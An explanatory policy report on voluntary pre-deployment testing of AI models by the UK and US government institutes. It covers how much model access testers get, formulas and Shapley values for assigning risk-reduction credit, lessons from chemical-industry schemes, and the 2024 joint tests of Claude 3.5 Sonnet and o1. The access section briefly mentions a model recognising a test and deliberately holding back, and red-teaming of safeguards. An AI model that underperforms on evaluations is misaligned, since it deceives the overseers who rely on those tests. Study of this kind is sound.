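# Voluntary pre-deployment testing agreements with government AI institutes, and how far they count as risk reduction

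## The testing agreements and the two government institutes

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. Since 2024 several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have let two government bodies do this with their most capable models. These are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US centre best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the second of the three names it has had. The companies take part under voluntary agreements on access and research, which no law requires and which give the government no power to block a release.

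The testers look for abilities that would help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. They also try to get past the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The developer receives the results and decides what to fix and when to launch. How much an agreement lowers the risk therefore depends largely on how much of the model the testers get to see and what the developer does after they report.

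### Where the institutes sit

The British government founded its institute in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can run some national-security tests, because the tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers can't judge whether a model gives correct help with a weapon unless they know the correct answer.

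The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It reports on its website that it has over 100 technical staff.

When ministers founded the institute, they wrote that it "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model. A year later, in *Our First Year*, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the government planned to give it a basis in an Act of Parliament, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence that the work required. In October 2026 the institute's website still described it as a research organisation within the department.

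The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and gave it new priorities. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, reported that the centre would now be industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research.

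The US centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Its budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's. It remains part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

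The centre does more than test American models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page first lists voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Further down, it lists assessing foreign models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That last duty fits poorly with the first ones, because the same small staff checks American models for danger and defends their developers against foreign regulation.

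CAISI cannot stop a release either. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the order authorises "any mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) points out that any binding rule would have to come from Congress.

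### The American memoranda and the British pledge

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties intend to do, and it does not usually create legally enforceable duties.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. The institute would receive access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. Government and company staff would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes had already signed their own agreement in April 2024, according to Ilott and Leung, and had since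 run several joint tests.

The announced outline does not set how many days before release a company must hand over a model, or define a major model. It also includes no duty on the company to act on the feedback and no promise to publish anything. Under the announced terms alone, a company could comply by handing over a model the day before launch. The memoranda may be more specific. When CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

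The British arrangement is looser than the American one, which began with a separate document for each company. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government secured a set of voluntary commitments, including a joint pledge by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give the new institute access to their latest models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI policy, describes this pledge in *Safety first?*

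The pledge did lead to early testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 5 February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing in the months since October 2023, at least six months before companies signed the American agreements. By its first anniversary, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, including some already on the market. Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. Their list, which they did not present as complete, omits Microsoft, the remaining company in the pledge.

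UK AISI has since put some of its relationships in writing too, usually after gaining access to the company's models. It announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind on its website, having by then tested the company's models for some time.

### One test from start to finish

A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to a model that is nearly ready to launch. The testers usually send requests to the model through an account, while the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer chooses which version to supply, and that choice greatly affects what the testers can learn.

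The testers then have until the launch, or until an earlier date if the developer needs the results sooner. Because the developer sets the launch date, it also sets the length of the test. Trump's June 2026 order, which comes closest to giving a public figure for that length, asked companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release but set no minimum.

Most of the work in that window goes into capability tests, which measure what the model is able to do. Ilott and Leung describe UK AISI's methods:

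- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to the model and give a quick reading of its abilities.
- In red-teaming, which in general means deliberate attempts to make a system fail so that somebody can fix the failures, specialists in a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model.
- Human uplift studies resemble randomised controlled trials. Researchers recruit people who stand for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and measure whether the model makes them better at a potentially harmful task.

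These methods differ in the time and resources they need as well as in what they measure. A benchmark can run overnight, while an uplift study needs participants, a comparison group and time for people to attempt the task. An uplift study comes closest to measuring what a government cares about, which is whether a person with the model can do damage that the same person could not do without it. Testers are also most likely to skip it when the testing window is short.

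In safeguard tests, which are separate from capability tests, testers try to defeat a model's protections. In the founding paper, the British government described a range of such tests, from automated or hand-written attacks on a complete system to closer study of single components. Weak safeguards matter little for now if the model does badly on capability tests, but they are dangerous if it scores high.

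When the testing window closes, the institute reports to the developer. NIST's 2024 announcement refers to feedback on "potential safety improvements", and the AI Security Institute says it supports companies' "safety-related decisions". The developer may fix a flaw before launch, fix it afterwards, or do nothing. Under the voluntary agreements, it needs no permission for any of these, and the institute does not issue a pass or fail. Ilott and Leung said that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that UK AISI never endorses a model as safe. According to the founding paper, evaluations may also fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that its safeguards work.

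The last step is publication, which covers only some results. techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, told its members that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive material. For example, the first results UK AISI published came from April 2024 tests of models that were already public, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Developers may also summarise the outside tests in a system card, the document published with a model to report its tests and risks. Outsiders often have to rely only on this summary, which is written by the company whose model was tested.

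CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This figure shows that testing happens regularly, but without the findings it is unclear how often a test led a company to change anything.

### Depths of access

Two equally long tests of the same model can differ widely in value if the testers in one have more access. Four kinds of access come up repeatedly.

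Testers using ordinary queries send requests and read the answers as a paying customer would, with every safeguard switched on. This shows how the product will behave in public and whether a determined user can talk it into something harmful, but it is a poor way to measure the model's ability. If testers ask 200 questions about producing a nerve agent and the model refuses them all, they learn that the refusals hold against plain questions, but not whether the model could have answered.

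A reduced-safeguard model is a version the developer supplies with some or all of the safeguards removed. If it answers 150 of the same 200 questions correctly, the testers know what the refusals are holding back, and so what an attacker would gain by defeating them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers "frequently" provide models in this form, which implies that they do not always do so. It also states that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across the government may take part. Classified testing goes beyond the unclassified evaluations on CAISI's own list of duties.

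Besides training a model to refuse, developers often run separate filters that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A tester with ordinary access sees only that something blocked the request, but one who knows how the filters work and which of them fired can attack each in turn. Knowing this partly makes up for lack of time. Criminals and foreign intelligence services can probe a released model for months, and testers with a few weeks can match some of that effort only if they start with knowledge that an attacker would have to discover.

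Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly hide this text from customers or show only a summary. With the full text, testers can see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it made a trivial slip that a second attempt would fix. They can also look for signs that the model recognised the test and held back. This evidence is imperfect because the written reasoning need not match the process that produced the answer, but without it testers can't tell a deliberate failure from an honest one.

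A developer can grant any of these kinds of access without the others. For example, a company might supply a model with its safeguards removed but withhold its reasoning text, or explain its filters in detail but let the institute test only the finished product. NIST's 2024 announcement referred simply to "access", which could mean all of these or only the shallowest.

### Dates

| Date | Event |
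|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK government founds the AI Safety Institute; Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have pledged access before release |
| By 5 February 2024 | The UK institute begins pre-deployment testing |
| April 2024 | UK and US institutes sign an agreement to work together |
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute announces memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
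| June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

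## Ways of counting a testing agreement as risk reduction

Giving an institute access to a model lowers risk only if the testers find a problem, someone makes a change because of it, and the change prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. Suppose an institute finds that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, and the developer retrains it to refuse. If the people who wanted that help can get it from a rival's model, the danger is almost unchanged, even though the test and the fix both worked.

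"Credit" here means the reduction in expected harm assigned to a party for something it did. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people counts as 10 expected deaths. For a single change that followed from a test, the calculation is:

credit = R × f × (1 − q)

R is the expected harm from the route the testers examined, such as a novice using the model to make a pathogen. f is the share of that harm that the change removes. q is the chance that the change would have happened without the agreement (the counterfactual), so 1 − q is the chance that the agreement made the difference.

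All the figures in this example are invented. R is 100 units of expected harm, and the developer's fix removes 10% of it, or 10 units. If there was a 60% chance that the developer would have made the same fix without the agreement, the agreement gets credit for 40% of those 10 units, or 4 units.

The credit depends heavily on q, the chance that the developer would have fixed the problem itself, which is very hard to observe. With the same test and the same fix, the credit is 7 units if q is 30% and 1 unit if q is 90%. The same error in q changes the credit by a larger proportion when q is high. Moving q from 90% to 80% doubles the credit, while moving it from 30% to 20% adds only a seventh. Someone who believes that developers would have fixed nearly everything themselves therefore needs a more careful estimate than someone who believes they would have fixed little.

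R may be even more uncertain, because experts can disagree by a factor of ten or more about the chance of an AI-assisted attack. This matters less when comparing two agreements that cover the same route, since R multiplies both, but it matters a great deal when comparing a testing agreement with another measure, such as tighter security around the model's files. R also covers only the route tested, so a biological weapons test does not count as reducing the risk of cyberattacks. A test shortly before launch can also do little about harm that arises inside the company before release.

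Estimating f requires predicting how attackers would respond. A filter that blocks one way of phrasing a request may remove very little harm, because an attacker can rephrase. Before a test takes place, f has to be an average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a 25% chance that the test leads to a fix that would remove 40% of the harm, then f is 10%.

The formula gives no credit for a test that finds nothing and leads to no changes. This can understate how much the agreement reduces risk, because a company that knows outsiders will attack its safeguards in March has a reason to strengthen them in February. An assessor who counts only the changes made after the institute's report will miss any improvements made before the test.

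### Precedent, duration and cost

An agreement can also make a second developer more likely to sign, in which case part of the second agreement's value counts toward the first. This precedent effect equals the increase in the second developer's chance of signing multiplied by the value of its agreement. If the first signature raises that chance by 15 percentage points and the second agreement would be worth 4 units, the precedent effect is worth 0.6 units. The increase is hard to establish because a government that has signed one developer would probably have approached the others anyway.

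The estimate of 4 units in the first example also depends on the fix working for the whole period over which R was counted, say one year. If attackers find a way around it after six months, half the benefit is lost. A fix that the developer carries over to its next model may work for longer than a year. Duration overlaps with q, so it is easy to apply the same discount twice. If the developer would certainly have found the flaw itself three months later, it is cleanest to set q at zero and count three months of benefit.

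Costs come off at the end. Testing takes up skilled staff on both sides, and it may delay a launch, along with whatever good the model would have done, such as helping defenders find holes in their software. It also means that more people can reach an unreleased model, possibly one with its safeguards removed. The full calculation is:

credit = R × f × (1 − q) × T + Δp × V − C

T is the length of the benefit as a fraction of the period, Δp is the rise in another developer's chance of signing, V is the value of that developer's agreement, and C is the cost. With a benefit lasting six months, the precedent above, and a cost of 0.5 units, the agreement is worth 2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.1 units. V includes its own q, because the second developer might also have fixed its flaws unaided.

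### What other voluntary programmes suggest about q

Measuring q directly would require observing the same company both with and without the agreement. Economists have come closer to this in pollution control, where they can compare thousands of factories.

Responsible Care is a voluntary programme that the US chemical industry's main trade association launched in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

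Pollution from chemical plants fell during the programme's first decade. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, still reports falling emissions from Responsible Care companies, including a 45% cut in sulphur oxides since 2017. But falling emissions are evidence that the programme worked only if members cut more than similar companies that never joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, made that comparison for 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison would confuse the programme's effect with differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They therefore used facts that help predict whether a company joined but should not affect how much a given plant pollutes, such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before the programme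 existed. They found that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Across all the plants, pollution was falling by about 4% a year.

In the formula, this result puts q close to 100%, because the general improvement would have come anyway, and the extra pollution at members' plants makes the credit negative. An earlier comparison had a similar result. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, and said that members had improved significantly more slowly.

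One explanation is that a scheme without penalties attracts companies with something to hide. King and Lenox describe how a poor performer can join to look like the better ones, or adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. If that is right, outside inspection should help, and there is some evidence that it did after the programme made third-party certification compulsory. In preliminary work, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions from members' plants then fell relative to those of other chemical plants. They also found that members' emissions remained higher throughout, and that certification made no statistically detectable difference to how fast they were declining.

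The choice of baseline can also exaggerate what a voluntary agreement achieved, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 Program shows. The programme ran from 1991 to 1995, and participants pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016). A company that had already cut its releases by 30% before the programme began could therefore meet the first target with three more percentage points and claim all 33 as its contribution. Companies also had other reasons to cut, such as the public disclosure of each plant's releases. Similarly, an AI developer could credit government testing for a safeguard it had already planned.

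For AI itself, the closest evidence comes from voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House starting in July 2023, a year before the first American testing agreements. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%.

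These scores measure whether a company's public record matched its promise, which can happen without the company changing anything. All 16 companies reported on what their models could do, which, as Wang and colleagues note, the market already rewards. Fourteen companies got full scores on marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no products that generate either. Both results show compliance, but they are almost no evidence that the promises had an effect.

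The seven companies that signed the commitments first scored an average of 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to sign testing agreements with the US institute, also had the two highest scores overall, and were the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitments. If careful companies sign first, the first agreements went to the developers most likely to have caught a flaw themselves, and their q is high. But the scores date from after those agreements, so they can't show what the two companies were doing beforehand.

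The chemical industry is an imperfect guide to AI testing because companies in early Responsible Care assessed themselves, while a testing agreement sends outsiders to examine a specific product and report its faults. A closer comparison is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that checks nuclear plants. According to King and Lenox, it twice chose to pass its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The AI agreements also provide outside inspection, but they give testers no comparable way to stop a release.

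The reasons for joining environmental programmes and testing agreements also differ. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) distinguish environmental programmes that offer companies a benefit, such as Mexico's, where a "clean" certificate delays inspections and fines, from those that rest on the threat of stricter rules and those, like Responsible Care, that an industry starts to repair its image. A developer that signs a testing agreement may want a better image, but it also gets help that it can't buy, such as checks against classified knowledge of weapons. Only a handful of companies lead AI development, so researchers can't compare those that sign with a large group of similar companies that don't. Nor can anyone count attacks that never happened the way plants report emissions.

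So the pollution studies are a good reason to distrust participation as proof of improvement, but they don't give a value for q. A sensible starting assumption is that q is well above half for ordinary weaknesses in safeguards, because the company's own red team, paid contractors and the public all look for the same things. It should be much lower where the institute knows something that the company doesn't. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed in 2025 after government testing are a better basis for estimating q than any average across industries.

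### Splitting the credit between developer and institute

Suppose a testing agreement prevented 4 units of harm by uncovering a flaw in a model. The developer and the institute can each truthfully claim all 4, because the institute would have found nothing if the developer hadn't given it access, and the developer would have missed the flaw without the institute's testers. Their claims add up to 8 units, twice the harm prevented.

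Whenever two parties are both necessary to a result, crediting each with all of it counts it twice. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who each put $1,000 into a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. If either donor withdrew, the project would fail, so each is credited with all 15 units, and the credit adds up to 30.

The Shapley value, devised by the American economist Lloyd Shapley, is one way to divide a joint result without counting any of it twice. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, one imagines the parties arriving one at a time, notes how much the total rises when each arrives, and averages each party's increases over every possible order.

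One developer and one institute can arrive in two orders. If the developer arrives first, it adds nothing because there is nobody to test the model, and the institute then adds 4 units. If the institute arrives first, it adds nothing and the developer then adds 4. Each party therefore adds 2 units on average.

For any number of parties n, the share of party i is:

share of i = sum over every group S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

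|S| is the number of parties in the group S, v(S) is the harm that group could prevent on its own, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the chance that the parties arriving before i are exactly those in S, and the second is the additional harm prevented when i joins them.

The formula can also include q. In the first example, the fix removes 10 units, and there is a 60% chance that the developer would have made it alone. The developer alone is worth 6 units, the institute alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 10. The developer's share is 8 units, the average of 6 and 10, and the institute's is 2, the average of 0 and 4. Of the developer's 8 units, 6 are for work it would probably have done anyway, and 2 are its half of the 4 units the agreement added.

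A simple counterfactual can give too little credit when one party can stand in for another. Suppose that the British and American institutes test a model together, and that either one alone would have found the flaw worth 4 units. Each institute then gets no counterfactual credit, even though one of them was needed. Under the Shapley value, each institute gets about 0.67 units and the developer gets about 2.67, because only the developer is irreplaceable. Sempere makes the same point about Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, while a simple counterfactual gives them none because either would have invented it without the other.

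The method also reduces the credit a company gets for setting a precedent. In the earlier example, the 0.6 units depended on the first developer, the second developer and the institute, so each gets 0.2. A company that claims the whole value of its rivals' agreements because it signed first is also taking credit for what its rivals and the institute contributed.

Once the other party has committed, the plain counterfactual is a better guide for a party that still has a decision to make than the Shapley value, which Sempere presents as better in general. Suppose an institute already has its staff and funding and is waiting for a model. A developer can sign and prevent 4 units of harm, or spend the same effort on a project of its own that prevents 3. Its Shapley share of the agreement is 2, so if it picks the option with the larger share, it will choose its own project and one more unit of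 harm will happen. The Shapley value is better for adding up credit afterwards across several parties.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. Sempere shows this by splitting a government into its separate ministries. If the institute, the department that funds it and the agency that supplies classified expertise count as three necessary parties, the developer's share of the 4 units drops from 2 to 1, even though its actions are the same.

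### Four views of what deserves credit

The formula gives credit only for harm that a change prevents, but many people who judge AI companies count something else. Some give credit for the commitment itself. This is common in scorecards, whose compilers need something they can check for every company on the same day. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Five of these record whether a company has signed up to or taken part in voluntary schemes and statements, including the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Wang and colleagues went further in one respect, giving OpenAI and Anthropic a point for sharing information with government because the two companies had signed memoranda with the US institute.

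Rewarding developers for signing avoids a fault in the formula. Under the formula, a careless developer can earn more than a careful one, because the careless developer's own staff miss more flaws and its q is lower. A reward for signing also comes early enough to influence a company's decision, whereas evidence that harm was prevented may never arrive.

The careless developer's agreement is worth more because there is more for the testers to catch. The extra danger the developer created lowers its overall standing, and an assessor should count that separately. The larger problem is that developers can easily withdraw their signatures. The Future of Life Institute itself found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at certain danger levels, and it called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

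For this reason the index also has a section on risk assessment, where reviewers grade only what companies have done. One of its six indicators is whether independent experts got meaningful access to a model before release, and OpenAI led the section partly because of its varied outside testing. This is better than counting signatures, but access is only the first step in reducing risk. A company could give excellent access, ignore every finding and still score well on that indicator. The Future of Life Institute also says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official company reports are truthful.

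Under a stricter view, only documented changes count. Wang and colleagues come closest to this view, since they accepted only public evidence. They also recommend that companies publish reports after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether it led them to do anything they would not otherwise have done. The argument for strictness is that companies interpret vague promises in their own favour. Salesforce, for example, said it had met a commitment on outside reporting of flaws through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security holes, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

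Counting only documented changes may miss the most valuable ones, because an institute that helps close a hole in a model's protection against weapons requests has good reason to keep quiet about it. The count is therefore a lower limit on credit, and a biased one, because the developer usually writes the document. A public record of a fix also leaves q unknown unless the developer explains who found the flaw and whether its own tests had missed it.

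Others think the main benefit is what governments learn. On this view, a test can be very valuable even if the developer changes nothing, because officials find out what the newest models can do and can prepare hospitals, power grids or legislation accordingly. The British government came close to this position in its case for founding UK AISI.

This can be true, as an example shows, again with invented figures. If five developers each account for 100 units of expected harm, a government measure that removes 20% of the total prevents 100 units. If what the institute learns raises the chance of that measure by 5 percentage points, the knowledge is worth 5 units, compared with 4 from the developer's own fix. The knowledge is worth more because a government measure can cover every company, not only the one that made the fix.

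But knowledge lowers risk only when somebody acts on it. If the officials who receive the institute's report can't or won't respond, the 5 points fall to zero. Officials could also learn much of the same information from an ordinary paid account after launch. The developer contributes most when it provides something that an account can't, especially a version of the model without safeguards or enough time to prepare before public release. Even then, much of the credit for the measure belongs to the government that adopted it.

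On the most sceptical view, the agreements reduce risk little or even increase it, because they may delay binding rules or make people feel safer than they are. King and Lenox explain how a shared code can work as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, so outsiders can't tell which ones to pressure. After an accident, a company can also point to its membership as proof that it wasn't negligent. They note that the chemical industry's association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. Innes and Sam (2008), writing about the 33/50 Program, suggest that some companies volunteer to attract fewer inspections and penalties, although the EPA denied offering this reward.

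In AI, sceptics can cite Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported on the Future of Life Institute's findings and concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement ready. Using the same invented figures as before, suppose a binding rule would remove 20% of the 500 units each year. If the agreements raise the chance of a one-year delay by 5 percentage points, they forgo an expected 5 units of reduction. That exceeds the 4 units gained from the fix, leaving a net loss of 1 unit.

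That loss occurs only if a rule was close enough to be delayed, which is hard to argue for the United States given the terms of Trump's June 2026 order. If a law does pass, earlier voluntary testing may improve it, because the institute will already have trained staff and working methods. Innes and Sam also accept that it can be sensible for a government to reduce its scrutiny if this leads companies to adopt practices that lower their costs of controlling pollution.

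False reassurance is the more immediate danger. A company can mention in a launch announcement that a government institute tested the model, and few customers will know that the test did not certify it as safe. The worry that agreements delay legislation has more force in Britain, where the institute was still waiting for its planned Act of Parliament in October 2026. Ministers may have had other reasons to wait, but the bill was easier to put off because companies were already letting the institute test their models.

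## The 2024 joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic first promised the British government early access to their models in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they agreed at a Downing Street meeting with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who wanted a new task force of officials to test the models for dangers. That task force later became UK AISI. In June 2023, Sunak told a technology conference that the companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

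The two sides had negotiated that wording but not what it meant in practice. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because testers can study a model more closely with its weights than by exchanging text with it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and handing them to one government would make it harder to turn down the next. Officials then realised that they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately admitted that they should never have made it. TIME reported that officials preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing access altogether.

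The testers used the models by chat, so the models stayed on the companies' computers, where staff could watch the tests and perhaps adjust a model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, said they could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that can plan advanced experiments with one can do the same with a dangerous virus. This probably works for testing general laboratory skill, but it works less well for facts specific to one weapon, and the government had argued that it should do the testing partly because it knew such secrets.

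The Ada Lovelace Institute also said that evaluators with this kind of access can observe some of a model's behaviour, but will find it very hard to tell whether it has unforeseen dangerous abilities unless they know what data the developer trained it on.

### From Bletchley to the first tests

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. He expected UK AISI to be ready for the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024. UKTN reported in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

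The testing agreement was voluntary, but ministers soon cited it in place of a law. When MPs asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether to expect an AI bill that session, she said no and then mentioned the agreement, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Sceptics of voluntary agreements expect governments to use them this way.

By the spring of 2024, Politico had reported that UK AISI could not get access to some developers' unreleased models. In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons. The MPs also wanted to know which models UK AISI had tested before release, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes the institute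 asked for. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the technology department did not respond when asked whether it had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide.

Whether a developer broke its commitment depends on which version of the commitment is applied. Under the June 2023 wording, a company that gave UK AISI priority access after launch could claim to have complied, because the commitment was to "early or priority" access. The committee judged the companies by the Bletchley version, in which testing came before release.

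In the same month, UK AISI stated that it had tested a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before deployment, and that leading companies had shown "real engagement". TIME later found that by January 2025 the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their public launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, though neither Google nor the institute had made that test public. Two people with knowledge of the test told TIME that it found no significant risks that weren't already known.

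Anthropic's test was the first of these to have much of a public record. Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, Anthropic gave UK AISI a near-final version, and UK AISI shared its results with the US institute. The US institute therefore saw results from an unreleased Anthropic model two months before it had its own agreement with the company. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's description of the test and argues that the access must have been shallow, because the company would have mentioned anything deeper. That inference is reasonable, though it rests on what Anthropic did not say.

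### How the institutes ran the joint tests

The US institute signed its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and that autumn it tested a model from each company alongside UK AISI. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on it on 19 November. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the November publication was the first time the two had shared results of parallel tests on an unreleased model.

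In the joint tests, each institute ran its own tests and compared findings with the other. They tested both models on biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, but tested the strength of safeguards only for Sonnet. They also ran the same tests on models already on the market. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. Such comparisons help show how much a release adds to what an attacker could already get.

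The institutes disclosed only that they had access for a "limited period", not how many days it lasted. They spent part of that time preparing. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running trial versions of the tests on a separate set of tasks, checking the results for faults that might hide the model's real ability, and fixing those faults before the full run.

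The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied often made errors when it used software tools or formatted its answers, so the testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from mistakes. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. They also noted that the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. Specialists from four other American agencies helped with the o1 tests, including the National Security Agency for cyber and the National Institutes of Health for biology.

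### What the tests found

These are the main scores that the US centre's parent agency published, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
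| UK: cyber tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Models have since moved far past this level, and by 2026 UK AISI was testing them on complete simulated attacks.

The cyber tasks were puzzles in which a model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. A model passed a puzzle if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. o1 made the clearest gain, on the American set, where it solved every puzzle that any reference model solved and three more, all in cryptography.

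The British scores for apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years of professional experience, are much less informative. The Sonnet test had only 14 such tasks, so the gap between 36% and 29% is a single solved task. The o1 test had 13, and the upgraded Sonnet's score on them rose to 46%. The o1 report gives two scores for o1, 46% in the opening summary and 36% in the results section. NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

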